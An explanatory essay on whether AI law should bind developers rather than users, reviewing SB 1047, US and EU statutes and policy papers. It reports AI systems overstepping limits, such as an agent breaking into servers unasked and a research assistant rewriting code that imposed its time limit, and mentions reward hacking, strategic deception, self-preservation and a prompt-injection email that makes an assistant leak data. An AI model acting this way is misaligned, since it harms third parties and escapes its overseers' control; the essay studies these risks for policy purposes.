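# Regulating AI developers rather than users because AI can cause harm without a bad actor

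## How harm without a bad actor becomes an argument for duties on developers

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by placing duties on the people who use AI systems, the businesses that deploy them, or the companies that build the underlying models. Criminal law already covers many users. Fraud, for example, is a crime even if a chatbot wrote the fraudulent letters. Since 2023 a number of researchers and legislators have argued for duties on the builders as well. One reason they give is that an AI model may do serious damage that nobody intended. Its makers train it in the usual way, someone gives it a harmless task, and the model carries out the task in a way no one asked for. Punishing users does little to prevent such harm, so on this view the law should place duties on the companies that make the models.

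The *developer* is the company that trains a model, such as OpenAI or Google; European Union (EU) law calls it the provider. The *deployer* is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its own activities or products, for instance a bank whose customer-service assistant runs on a rented model. The *user* gives the system its instructions. One company fills all three roles when its engineers try out their own new model. Such *internal use*, meaning a developer's own use of a model, released or not, matters here because no outside customer is involved. Most of the laws at issue concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators usually define by the computing power used to train them. Many of these models now work as *agents*, which plan a task and then, with little supervision, carry it out by running programs, sending messages or logging in to other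 computers.

*Harm without a bad actor* is harm that an AI system causes although no developer, deployer or user intended it, whether or not anyone was careless. *Misuse* is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. *Misalignment* occurs when a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. Carelessness is a person's failure to take a precaution that a sensible person would have taken. Misalignment and carelessness can occur together, since a more careful company might have caught a misaligned model before it did damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, draws a similar distinction between malicious use and malfunctions. Its malfunctions range from flawed code and invented facts to *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model.

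A model can do something nobody asked for because developers train it towards a measurable objective that captures only part of what they want. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared setting a goal for an AI system to writing a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so the other party can keep to its letter and still defeat its purpose. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, lists two ways people may introduce such behaviour during design and development. In reward hacking, a model learns to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that suited its training and then pursues it where it no longer fits. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an AI research assistant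 that was working under a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code that imposed the limit instead of finishing the task.

### One break-in, three versions

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computers and copies its files. The possible legal responses depend on how the break-in happened.

In one version, a criminal tells the agent to find a way into the company's network, perhaps posing as a security tester so that the model does not refuse. This is misuse, and a law aimed at users fits it well. Prosecutors can charge him with computer intrusion even though his tool was unusual, and the prospect of prison may deter others. The police may fail to find him, or he may live abroad, but computer crime has always posed those problems.

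Now suppose the deployer set the agent up badly. A wholesaler uses it to match invoices against suppliers' records. To save time, the wholesaler's technicians give the agent an administrator's password and don't limit which machines it may enter. When a record is missing, the agent fetches it from a part of a supplier's network that it has no permission to enter. The clerk who asked for the invoices did nothing wrong, so a law that punishes malicious users doesn't apply to anyone here. A law on deployers can apply to the wholesaler, and the supplier might also sue it for carelessness. The EU's AI Act contains a roughly similar duty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that deployers of systems in the Act's high-risk category must take technical and organisational measures to use a system according to its instructions. Matching invoices would probably fall outside that category.

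In the remaining version, the break-in happens during the developer's own tests. Engineers give an unreleased model a difficult task. The model finds something useful on another company's server and exploits a security flaw to get in. Nobody told it to break in, and no customer has ever had access to it. The only user is the engineer who typed the instructions, and computer-crime statutes generally punish people who meant to break in or knew they were doing so. There is no separate deployer either. Any legal response must therefore apply to the developer, either by making it pay afterwards or by setting rules beforehand for how it tests, contains and monitors its models. The nearest real event happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

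### The argument and what it needs

Set out in steps, the argument for developer duties looks like this:

1. Ordinary development can produce a model that causes grave harm nobody intended.
2. Deterring users cannot prevent harm that no user chose.
3. The developer is the party best placed to detect and prevent such harm.
4. Waiting for the harm to happen is unacceptable.
5. Therefore the law should place duties on developers, and those duties should apply before harm occurs.

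Premise 1 claims that models sometimes use means nobody asked for, and that the resulting harm can be grave. The first claim is fairly well established. The second is harder to show, at least if "grave" means loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of properties that might lead to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. Three raters scored each study on whether it measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole of the property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. No study scored high on the last of these. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious gaps, not that the risk is small. The verdict was weak even though they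 had chosen the studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. However, the models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, which is a long time ago in this field.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argued that because developers already train models against harmful behaviour, an agent with a harmless objective was increasingly unlikely to find and carry out a plan that overtly hurts someone. The Hugging Face breach is evidence against that forecast. It does not prove the catastrophic version of Premise 1, because a break-in at one company is far less serious than a model that nobody can shut down. The premise is therefore well supported for harms the size of a serious computer crime, but less so for catastrophes. This matters for any law whose duties refer only to catastrophes.

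Premise 2 is close to true by definition. Threats of punishment work by influencing choices, and if no user chose the harm, there is no such choice to influence. But people also choose how careful to be. If the wholesaler had expected to pay for whatever its agent did, it would have thought harder about that password. The premise holds without qualification only where no care by users or deployers would have helped, and the clearest case is harm during the developer's own testing. Even where care would help, users may not take enough of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, pointed to OpenAI's advice that customers avoid high-stakes uses. He objected that such advice puts the burden on users, many of whom have little interest in preventing risks to others.

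Premise 3 is a comparison. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, compares developers with downstream users, who often know less about how a model works and cannot adjust its training data or teach it to refuse requests. Developers do seem better placed than their customers, but that does not mean they can ensure a model is safe. They cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in a new model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harm. One might conclude that the law can require developers to test, contain and report, but not to guarantee safety. Russell went further, arguing that AI companies should have to show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them, as makers of aircraft and medicines must, and that if they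 cannot, "so be it". Yet he also conceded that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit exactly those systems that threaten human survival.

The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the numbered version, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. If developers were best placed to prevent the harm and also had every reason to do so, no law would be necessary. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption openly. The usual explanation for the divergence is competition. A company that spends an extra three months on testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the harm it avoids would have fallen on strangers. Anyone who thinks reputation and the fear of lawsuits already give developers enough reason for care will reject the argument, even if they accept the rest of it.

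Premise 4 requires harm that is too large to repair or compensate. The law routinely deals with smaller harms after they happen. Someone suffers a loss and sues, and the next company is more careful. Bengio argued that this method fails for very capable systems, because people tend to close loopholes only after a system has exploited them, and with a powerful enough system each round could cause major or irreversible damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that in nuclear power, the damage from a single accident can exceed any operator's ability to pay. If an accident bankrupts the company responsible, the right to sue it is worth little.

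The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too soon may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence does not justify doing nothing when the possible harm is irreversible, but they recommend sustained investment in better evaluation and attention in proportion to the evidence. Those recommendations support a duty to test and report much more strongly than they support a ban.

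The conclusion does not specify which duty developers should have. Requiring them to publish a safety plan or to obtain a licence would satisfy it. It also leaves duties on deployers and users in place, but people who think the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves reject it outright.

### The 2023 statements

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early, detailed case for regulating developers. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, though they did not necessarily all agree with every claim. The paper warned that future models might endanger public safety through either "misuse or accident". It argued that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed because of three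 problems.

The *unexpected capabilities problem* is that a developer may not know what its model can do. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have appeared quite suddenly, though some researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. No one can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and new abilities turn up after release, when customers train the model further or connect it to other software. None of this requires a malicious user. Still, Anderljung and colleagues mostly describe the danger of unexpected abilities being used by people the developer did not foresee, and they remark that criminals and hostile states are harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical sectors.

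Their *deployment safety problem* combines two difficulties. Developers struggle to specify what they want from a model and to make sure that it complies. This is Bengio's contract problem, and it can arise without a bad actor. Developers also struggle against people who try to defeat their safeguards. For example, an attacker unknown to the user might send an email containing hidden instructions, which the user's AI assistant reads and obeys by sending out the user's private data, even though the user did nothing wrong.

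In the same discussion, Anderljung and colleagues note that whether a model's output does damage may depend on a context the developer never sees. The same copywriting skill can serve a company's internal newsletter or a propagandist. With misuse, the deployer sometimes knows more than the developer and so may be better placed to prevent harm. But a developer doesn't need to know anything about the customer to know that its model should not carry out a break-in that nobody ordered. Premise 3 is therefore stronger for misalignment than for much misuse.

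The *proliferation problem* depends almost entirely on malicious users. Training a frontier model is expensive but running one is cheap, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. Models spread when developers publish them, rivals reproduce them, or thieves take them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. The paper's concern is that dangerous abilities will reach criminals and adversary governments. A misaligned model would remain misaligned even when honest people used it, but the paper does not develop that point.

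Anderljung and colleagues come nearest to the case of the break-in during testing when they discuss licences. They consider requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps another to develop one. They give two main reasons for regulating development as well as release. The first is a worry about misuse, since thieves can steal a model before its release. The second, which holds even if everyone involved is honest, is that companies use models internally before releasing them, or without ever meaning to release them, so a model can have large effects before the public sees it. They would keep licences for the highest-risk activities, and they warn that premature rules might entrench poor methods and burden safety research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that American and European rules in 2025 still dealt primarily with systems for outside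 users and had gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight.

Bengio and Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, the month *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. Bengio's testimony links to the paper, so the two are not fully independent, but Bengio is more explicit about the absence of a bad actor. He first discusses a malicious person using an AI system, then "someone with no malicious intent" operating a powerful one. He also distinguishes deliberate harm, unintended harm from a faulty tool, and loss of control. Even so, he thought that people contribute to the harm in every case, through negligence or poor understanding if not malice, so regulating human conduct can help. The duties he proposed included documented safety analysis before training and again before deployment.

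Russell named breaking into other computer systems as one of the behaviours that should get an AI system taken off the market immediately, possibly with a fine for its provider. Taking the model off the market would not have helped with the break-in during testing, because it was never on the market. Russell's proposed "termination obligation" would do more, because it would require providers to build in an effective way to shut down a system and all its copies, and to use it when they detect certain conditions, such as the system replicating itself.

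### What misuse alone would justify

Misuse can justify duties on developers even without misalignment. If a developer can teach its model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, and the police cannot find everyone who might make such a request, then misuse is reason enough to require the refusals. *From Turing to Tomorrow* bases much of its case for frontier regulation on abilities that people can use for good or harm. Kierans and colleagues find the same logic in nuclear law, under which a plant operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if its own security was inadequate. A law that binds developers therefore does not prove that its drafters accepted the argument from harm without a bad actor.

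The argument supports additional duties on developers. Screening customers, blocking weapons requests and guarding a model against theft all make sense if people are the only danger. Requirements to check whether a model deceives its testers, or to limit what it can access during testing, make much more sense if the model itself may misbehave. Uuk and colleagues note that tests for the ability to persuade people or to replicate autonomously are relevant to both misuse and loss of control. A duty to report serious incidents is also relevant to both. A misaligned model can do harm while only well-meaning staff have access to it, whereas outsiders can misuse a model only once they gain access through release, theft or some other means.

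Four questions make it possible to compare laws, bills and lawsuits on this point:

1. *Does the text name harm without a human wrongdoer?* A statute may mention loss of control or a model's unrequested conduct in so many words, or it may speak only of "risk" and leave the cause open.
2. *Who bears the duty?* It may fall on the developer, the deployer, the user, or several of them at once.
3. *What triggers it?* Possible triggers include the computing power used in training, a model's release, its internal use, an incident, or actual damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would have the law cover large developers as companies, whatever particular model they happen to be building. A duty that begins at release comes too late for the break-in during testing.
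4. *Would misuse alone have justified it?* To find out, imagine that models only ever do what somebody tells them to do, and ask whether a sensible legislator would still have written the provision.

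## Laws aimed at users, and the case for regulating use

Laws against misuse mostly resemble older criminal laws. They punish a person who commits a specified act with a specified state of mind. A prosecutor doesn't have to show how the tool worked or whether its maker was careful. In the United States, Congress and the White House have adopted or considered laws and orders of this kind on fake intimate images, computer break-ins and impersonation scams.

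### Deepfakes, break-ins and scams

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) made it a crime to publish intimate images of people online without their consent. The Act covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from genuine images. It applies to forgeries made with AI or any other software. A person who makes a forgery but shows it to nobody does not break this law. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill, would let victims sue people who knowingly produce such forgeries. The Senate passed it in January 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

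What prosecutors must prove depends on the victim's age. If the victim is an adult, the publisher must have acted knowingly and either intended or caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. If the victim is under 18, the publisher must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

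A man who posts a forged nude of a colleague as a joke, expecting her to laugh, can therefore commit the crime if the image damages her reputation. The Act covers some harm that nobody intended, but only where a person decided to publish. If an AI agent running a shop's social media account posts such an image without any employee knowing, it is hard to name anyone who knowingly published it. This is somewhat arguable, because, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Congress defined neither "knowingly" nor "publish".

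The Act also requires online platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. A platform can violate it without intending harm. But the duty begins only when a victim makes a request, and it applies mainly to sites and apps that host what their users post. A company that trained the image model has no duty to remove anything unless it also runs such a platform.

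The White House relied on existing crimes to address AI-assisted computer break-ins. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing federal laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI" to illegally access or damage a computer. It mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully and then use the data for a crime. The order creates no new offences, as the law firm Linklaters noted in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Prosecutors may bring more of these cases, but they must still prove the act and state of mind required by the older statutes, and the hacker faces prison. The courts will have to decide how hacking law treats an intrusion that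 no person intended.

The order treats developers much more gently. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order also rules out reading these provisions as authorising compulsory licensing of new models. The government's classified tests are meant to measure how well a model can attack computers, which is sensible if the worry is that criminals or foreign states will use it. The order doesn't mention a model's tendency to attack computers without being told to, which is a different property.

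In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also wrote that federal policy appeared to be shifting away from safety, in the sense of aligning models with human values, and towards security against outside threats. The Service reported that the White House's policy framework of March 2026 recommended working with industry on plans to mitigate potential concerns, but that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

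In December 2025, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025), which would forbid anyone to replicate a person's voice or image "with the intent to defraud", with or without AI. It would also forbid impersonating a business or government body to deceive people. The FTC would enforce the law as a consumer protection rule, so scammers would face civil penalties under this bill, not prison. The bill had not advanced past introduction when Steptoe updated its tracker in February 2026.

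The scam bill would also cover people who give a scammer substantial help when they know, or reasonably should know, what the scammer is doing. This might include a voice-cloning company that kept serving a customer after repeated complaints about him. The provision would be much harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model with millions of customers it knows nothing about, and it would not cover harm that AI causes without a scammer.

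One clause in the bill applies regardless of intent. It would require anyone who makes a call or sends a text in which AI imitates a human to disclose it. A dental practice whose AI assistant calls patients to confirm appointments would break this rule if it forgot the disclosure, even if its purpose was honest. So a law can regulate the use of AI without requiring bad intent, although the bill's clauses on fraud and forgery do require it.

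When Congressman Vern Buchanan announced a similar bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, he said that "if you use AI to defraud Americans, you will be prosecuted". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for urgent action against AI scams in a statement for the announcement by Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The European Union has gone further with "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The amendment followed a scandal over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the European Commission and regulators in Britain and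 Ireland had opened formal investigations into sexualised images of the kind Grok had generated.

The ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, applies to both makers and users, but on different terms. A provider may not supply a system intended to produce this material, or a general image tool that lacks reasonable safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of producing the material. According to the preamble, the ban on use does not cover accidental generation. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so the case of a teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home is left to national criminal law.

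The provider in this case is whoever supplies the finished system, whether or not they trained the underlying model. If a small firm builds an app on an image model that somebody else published, the firm is the app's provider. The ban also lets companies develop a model that can produce nudes, because the duty begins when they put a system on the market or into service.

A photo editor might sometimes remove people's clothes when the customer has asked only for a new background. The customer has done nothing wrong, but the provider appears to be in breach if the fault is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguard against it. The wording covers what the system produces, whether or not anybody asked for it. This seems to be a side effect of the drafting, since the preamble mostly discusses misuse, which would have justified the whole provision on its own. The preamble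 lists refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and ways of detecting abuse, and it says providers should respond when people get around these safeguards.

Breaches can cost up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). Announcing the ban, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that removing content once the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Her argument supports rules that apply before the harm is done, and she assumes that somebody means to abuse the tool.

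### The case for regulating use

Opponents of developer duties think the law should regulate how AI is used rather than the technology itself. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, made this case in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), an open letter against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have placed safety duties on developers. Ng distinguished a technology, which people can apply in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor, for example, is a technology that somebody can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers pay for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be of much use. There might be fewer guided bombs, but there would also be no blenders or dialysis machines. In his view, regulators can sensibly assess the risks of a particular application, such as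 a blender, and can ban some applications outright.

A motor manufacturer does not know what its customers will build, and the developer of a general-purpose model knows even less, since the same model may draft a will or debug a video game. Ng argued that no developer can guarantee that nobody will adapt its model to a harmful use. People have repeatedly found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. With an *open-weight* model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, they can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. Ng knew of no defence against this. If Ng is right, a law that holds developers responsible for such harm would require them to do something they cannot do.

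Ng also cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the claim that safety is a property of applications and not of models. For example, an email asking a customer to log in and confirm an order can be legitimate or a phishing attack, depending on who sends it and where the link leads. The model that wrote the text lacks this information, so testing the model more thoroughly would not help. An email provider that checks links, or a bank that delays suspicious transfers, has a better chance of stopping the fraud.

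Developer duties may fall hardest on those who share their work. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but a university group that publishes an open-weight model can do neither once strangers have downloaded it. If the law made the group responsible for what those strangers do, it would be prudent not to publish. Small companies and researchers would then lose the open models they build on, while the largest companies could keep offering their models through their own websites. Ng worried particularly about open-source developers, and thought everyone is better off if anyone can do basic AI research and share the results. France, Germany and Italy had raised related concerns in 2023 about the EU's plans for general-purpose models.

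Laws about uses may also last longer. The TAKE IT DOWN Act will apply to forgeries made with software not yet invented. Laws that define the most capable models by computing power or some other technical measure become outdated sooner. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that many such definitions, written before developers began training models to reason at length, would have missed the new reasoning models even though these were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold can also cover too much, because more ordinary models cross it as the technology improves, and the law begins to apply to small firms that may be unable to comply.

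Another argument for regulating use is fairness, since laws on use leave honest people alone. A law against fraud does not restrict the millions of people who use AI to write letters and edit photographs. Several recent proposals would protect developers as well as users from responsibility for other people's crimes. The RISE Act of 2025, listed in Steptoe's tracker, would give some developers immunity from civil lawsuits if they met certain conditions. Ball wants developers to meet higher safety standards and would protect those that do from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

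### The trouble with rules on use

Ball accepts that the law should punish people who use AI for fraud, and expects such punishment to remain the main way of policing illegal conduct. But Ball objects to relying on it alone, and to the form that regulation of use often takes. Many such laws require a business to assess risks and file documents before it uses AI at all. Ball's examples include Colorado's AI law of 2024 and the impact assessments in the EU's AI Act. A handful of companies build frontier models, but almost any employer, bank or hospital may use one, so preventive rules on use can spread compliance costs across the whole economy. Ball also doubts that more paperwork helps anyone learn what responsible use looks like.

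This criticism doesn't apply to Executive Order 14409's instruction to prosecutors or to the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, since neither requires paperwork from honest businesses. It does apply to the kind of regulation that Ng's blender example suggests, in which officials assess risky applications before anyone gets hurt. Supporters of regulating use can choose cheap laws that act late or preventive laws that many more people must obey, but they can't claim both low cost and early protection for the same policy.

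Acting late also has drawbacks. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a single day. Under a law that only punishes users, the police would have to pursue each case at taxpayers' expense. The developer might have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000, even though one change to the model might stop more of them than years of prosecutions.

Deepfakes provide some evidence of this problem. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight of the women were online at the time. Many of the other members appeared on pages that advertised nudification tools next to their names or portraits, or in search results for pages that may no longer exist, so not all 50 necessarily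 had fake images in circulation. They argue that the EU's rules apply only after the harm is done, rely on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites that are often offshore.

The audit did not test the effect of a 48-hour removal rule like the American one. But a prosecutor or regulator will have trouble acting against an anonymous site in another jurisdiction, whatever the deadline. Shultz and colleagues want rules further up the supply chain, for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and search engines as well as the makers of the tools. Lawmakers can therefore move responsibility away from the user without moving it all the way to the company that trained the model.

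Ball's fraud example and the deepfake audit both concern misuse by many wrongdoers, and the difficulty is catching them all. A law aimed at users' choices cannot address harm that no user chose, such as the break-in during a developer's own tests, and more police would not help.

A defender of regulating use can reasonably reply that rules on use don't have to require intent, as the disclosure clause in the scam bill shows. The law could make whoever runs an AI agent responsible for what it does, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. The wholesaler with the careless password would then have to pay. The same rule could cover the test, because a developer that runs its own model is also a user.

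But then the law on use becomes a law on developers, at least while they are testing. It would require OpenAI or Google to contain and monitor the model, and calling the company a user would make little practical difference. It would still not govern how the company trains the model. The rule might also be harsh on ordinary customers, since a clerk may have no way of knowing that this version of the model tends to look for passwords when it gets stuck.

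### Which objections apply when nobody intended the harm

Developers cannot foresee every use of their models, which is a good objection to much of the case for regulating them because of misuse. The objection is much weaker when the customer's purpose was harmless, because the developer has no criminal plan to predict. Developers also struggle to predict how a new model will behave with honest users, but that is a reason to require them to test it before giving it access to the internet.

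The same distinction applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about safety. Whether a persuasive email is dangerous depends on who sends it. But a model that tends to break into computers when a task gets difficult has that tendency wherever it is used, whether in a hospital or a games studio. Ng is right that nobody can certify a blender by examining its motor, but an inspector can discover on a workbench that a motor catches fire under a normal load, and then every blender containing it is unsafe. How much damage the tendency does still depends on the application. An agent with no network connection cannot break into a supplier's server, so deployers keep some responsibility even for a badly behaved model.

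Ng's main evidence that nobody can make a model safe from misuse is jailbreaks and further training, which both involve people trying to defeat the safeguards. Nobody in the test is trying to do that. Controlling AI systems is still not easy, and Ball thinks researchers will probably never do it "perfectly". Developers could not comply with a law that required perfect behaviour, whether or not anyone was trying to defeat the safeguards. But some precautions don't depend on solving the control problem. For example, engineers can disconnect a test machine from the internet without knowing why the model misbehaves.

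How a duty on developers affects open-weight models depends on what it requires. Ball notes that developers of these models often cannot monitor how people use them and cannot guarantee that the safeguards will stay in place. A duty to watch customers is therefore close to a ban on open publication. Open developers can meet a duty to test a model before publishing it, or to contain it during those tests, as well as anyone else. But Stuart Russell wanted developers to be able to switch off every copy of a dangerous system, and nobody can do that with a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The objection does apply to the no-bad-actor argument here, because a published model may turn out to be misaligned even if everyone who downloaded it is honest.

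Some objections apply equally whether the duties are meant to stop terrorists from misusing a model or to prevent harm by the model itself. Fixed thresholds go out of date in either case. Ball also fears that lawyers, doctors, media companies and others whose work AI threatens would lobby a central AI regulator and could use its powers to slow the technology down. This objection to giving one agency control over frontier models is just as strong if the danger is misalignment.

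Ball instead proposes letting private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers that choose to join. The standards could include work on alignment and control as well as protection against jailbreaks. But the main benefit of joining is protection from lawsuits over misuse by customers. If a developer's own model broke into another company's systems during testing, no customer would be to blame, and the victim could sue whether or not the developer had joined.

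## California's SB 1047

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill to place safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. Both houses of the California Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill covered some grave harms that a model might cause without anyone telling it to, but public debate was mostly about terrorists and hackers. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), differs considerably from the one Wiener introduced.

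### Which models and what duties

The bill applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million at market prices. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the most advanced models in June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that computing power. A company could also create a covered model by *fine-tuning* an existing one (training it further on new data), if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

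The bill placed most duties on the developer, the company that trained the model. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for the risk of "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down. The company had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary, and put senior staff in charge of following it. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm.

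The bill also required a developer to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, "reasonable evaluation" or complying with the law. The developer could not release the model or use it in these other ways if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, it would also have needed an independent audit every year. The bill separately required the developer to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them.

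These rules would have covered much internal use. A company would have had to assess an unreleased model before its own programmers could use it for routine work, just as it would before selling the model.

The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that had just crossed the cost threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction before anyone was hurt.

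### Critical harm, clause by clause

The bill listed four kinds of critical harm. In each case a covered model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

The weapons clause covered creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. It didn't specify who makes or uses the weapon, so in principle it could have applied to a model acting alone. But the obvious case is a person who gets help from a model, and that kind of misuse would have been reason enough to include the clause.

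The cyberattack clause covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. The harm had to result from "a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," the attack. Instructions require someone to follow them, but a model could also conduct an attack itself, either on a hacker's orders or as a destructive way of completing a harmless task. The clause applied in both cases. The version before the Assembly committee in June had mentioned only cyberattacks, without distinguishing between a model that carries one out and a model that gives advice.

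The bill's autonomous-conduct clause came closest to covering harm without a bad actor. It applied to the same scale of casualties or damage when a model acted "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The model's conduct had to result in death, serious injury, or property damage or loss. The conduct also had to be such that, "if committed by a human", it would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would amount to soliciting or aiding such a crime.

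Comparing the model's conduct to the same conduct by a human is a clever way to avoid criminal law's usual requirement of a guilty state of mind, which nobody knows how to establish for a model. But the clause doesn't fully specify the imagined human's state of mind. Wiping a hospital's records is a crime if done on purpose, but may not be if done by honest mistake. The June version had specified a human "with the requisite mental state", so a court would have assumed the guilty mind. The final text left those words out, though it also replaced a narrower list of "serious or violent" felonies with a wider range of crimes.

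The clause can also cover harm that a person intended. A criminal who tells an agent to empty bank accounts and then leaves it running has given it limited oversight. A legislator worried only about criminals might therefore have wanted a clause like this, to stop a company from arguing that the agent, not the customer, had committed the crime. Still, there would be less need to consider whether the agent's conduct would be a crime if a human had done it if every case involved a human offender.

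Finally, a catch-all clause covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, whatever their cause.

SB 1047's high threshold for harm limited what the bill could achieve. Its autonomous-conduct clause covered only mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a break-in at one company would rarely cause that much. The bill's main duties therefore concerned catastrophes, for which the evidence that AI causes harm no one requested is weakest.

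### Unrequested behaviour as a safety incident

The definition of a reportable incident was more explicit. It included the theft or escape of a model's *weights* (its numerical parameters), the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm. It also included a model autonomously engaging in behaviour "other than at the request of a user", which implies that legislators thought a model could act without being told to.

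However, developers would have had to report an event only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". They would not have had to report an agent that deleted the wrong folder, even though nobody asked it to do that. The break-in during testing is a harder case. The Attorney General could argue that a model which attacks one server unprompted may later attack a more important one. The company could reply that the incident had revealed an existing risk rather than increased it. Under that reading, companies could choose not to report some of the most informative warnings.

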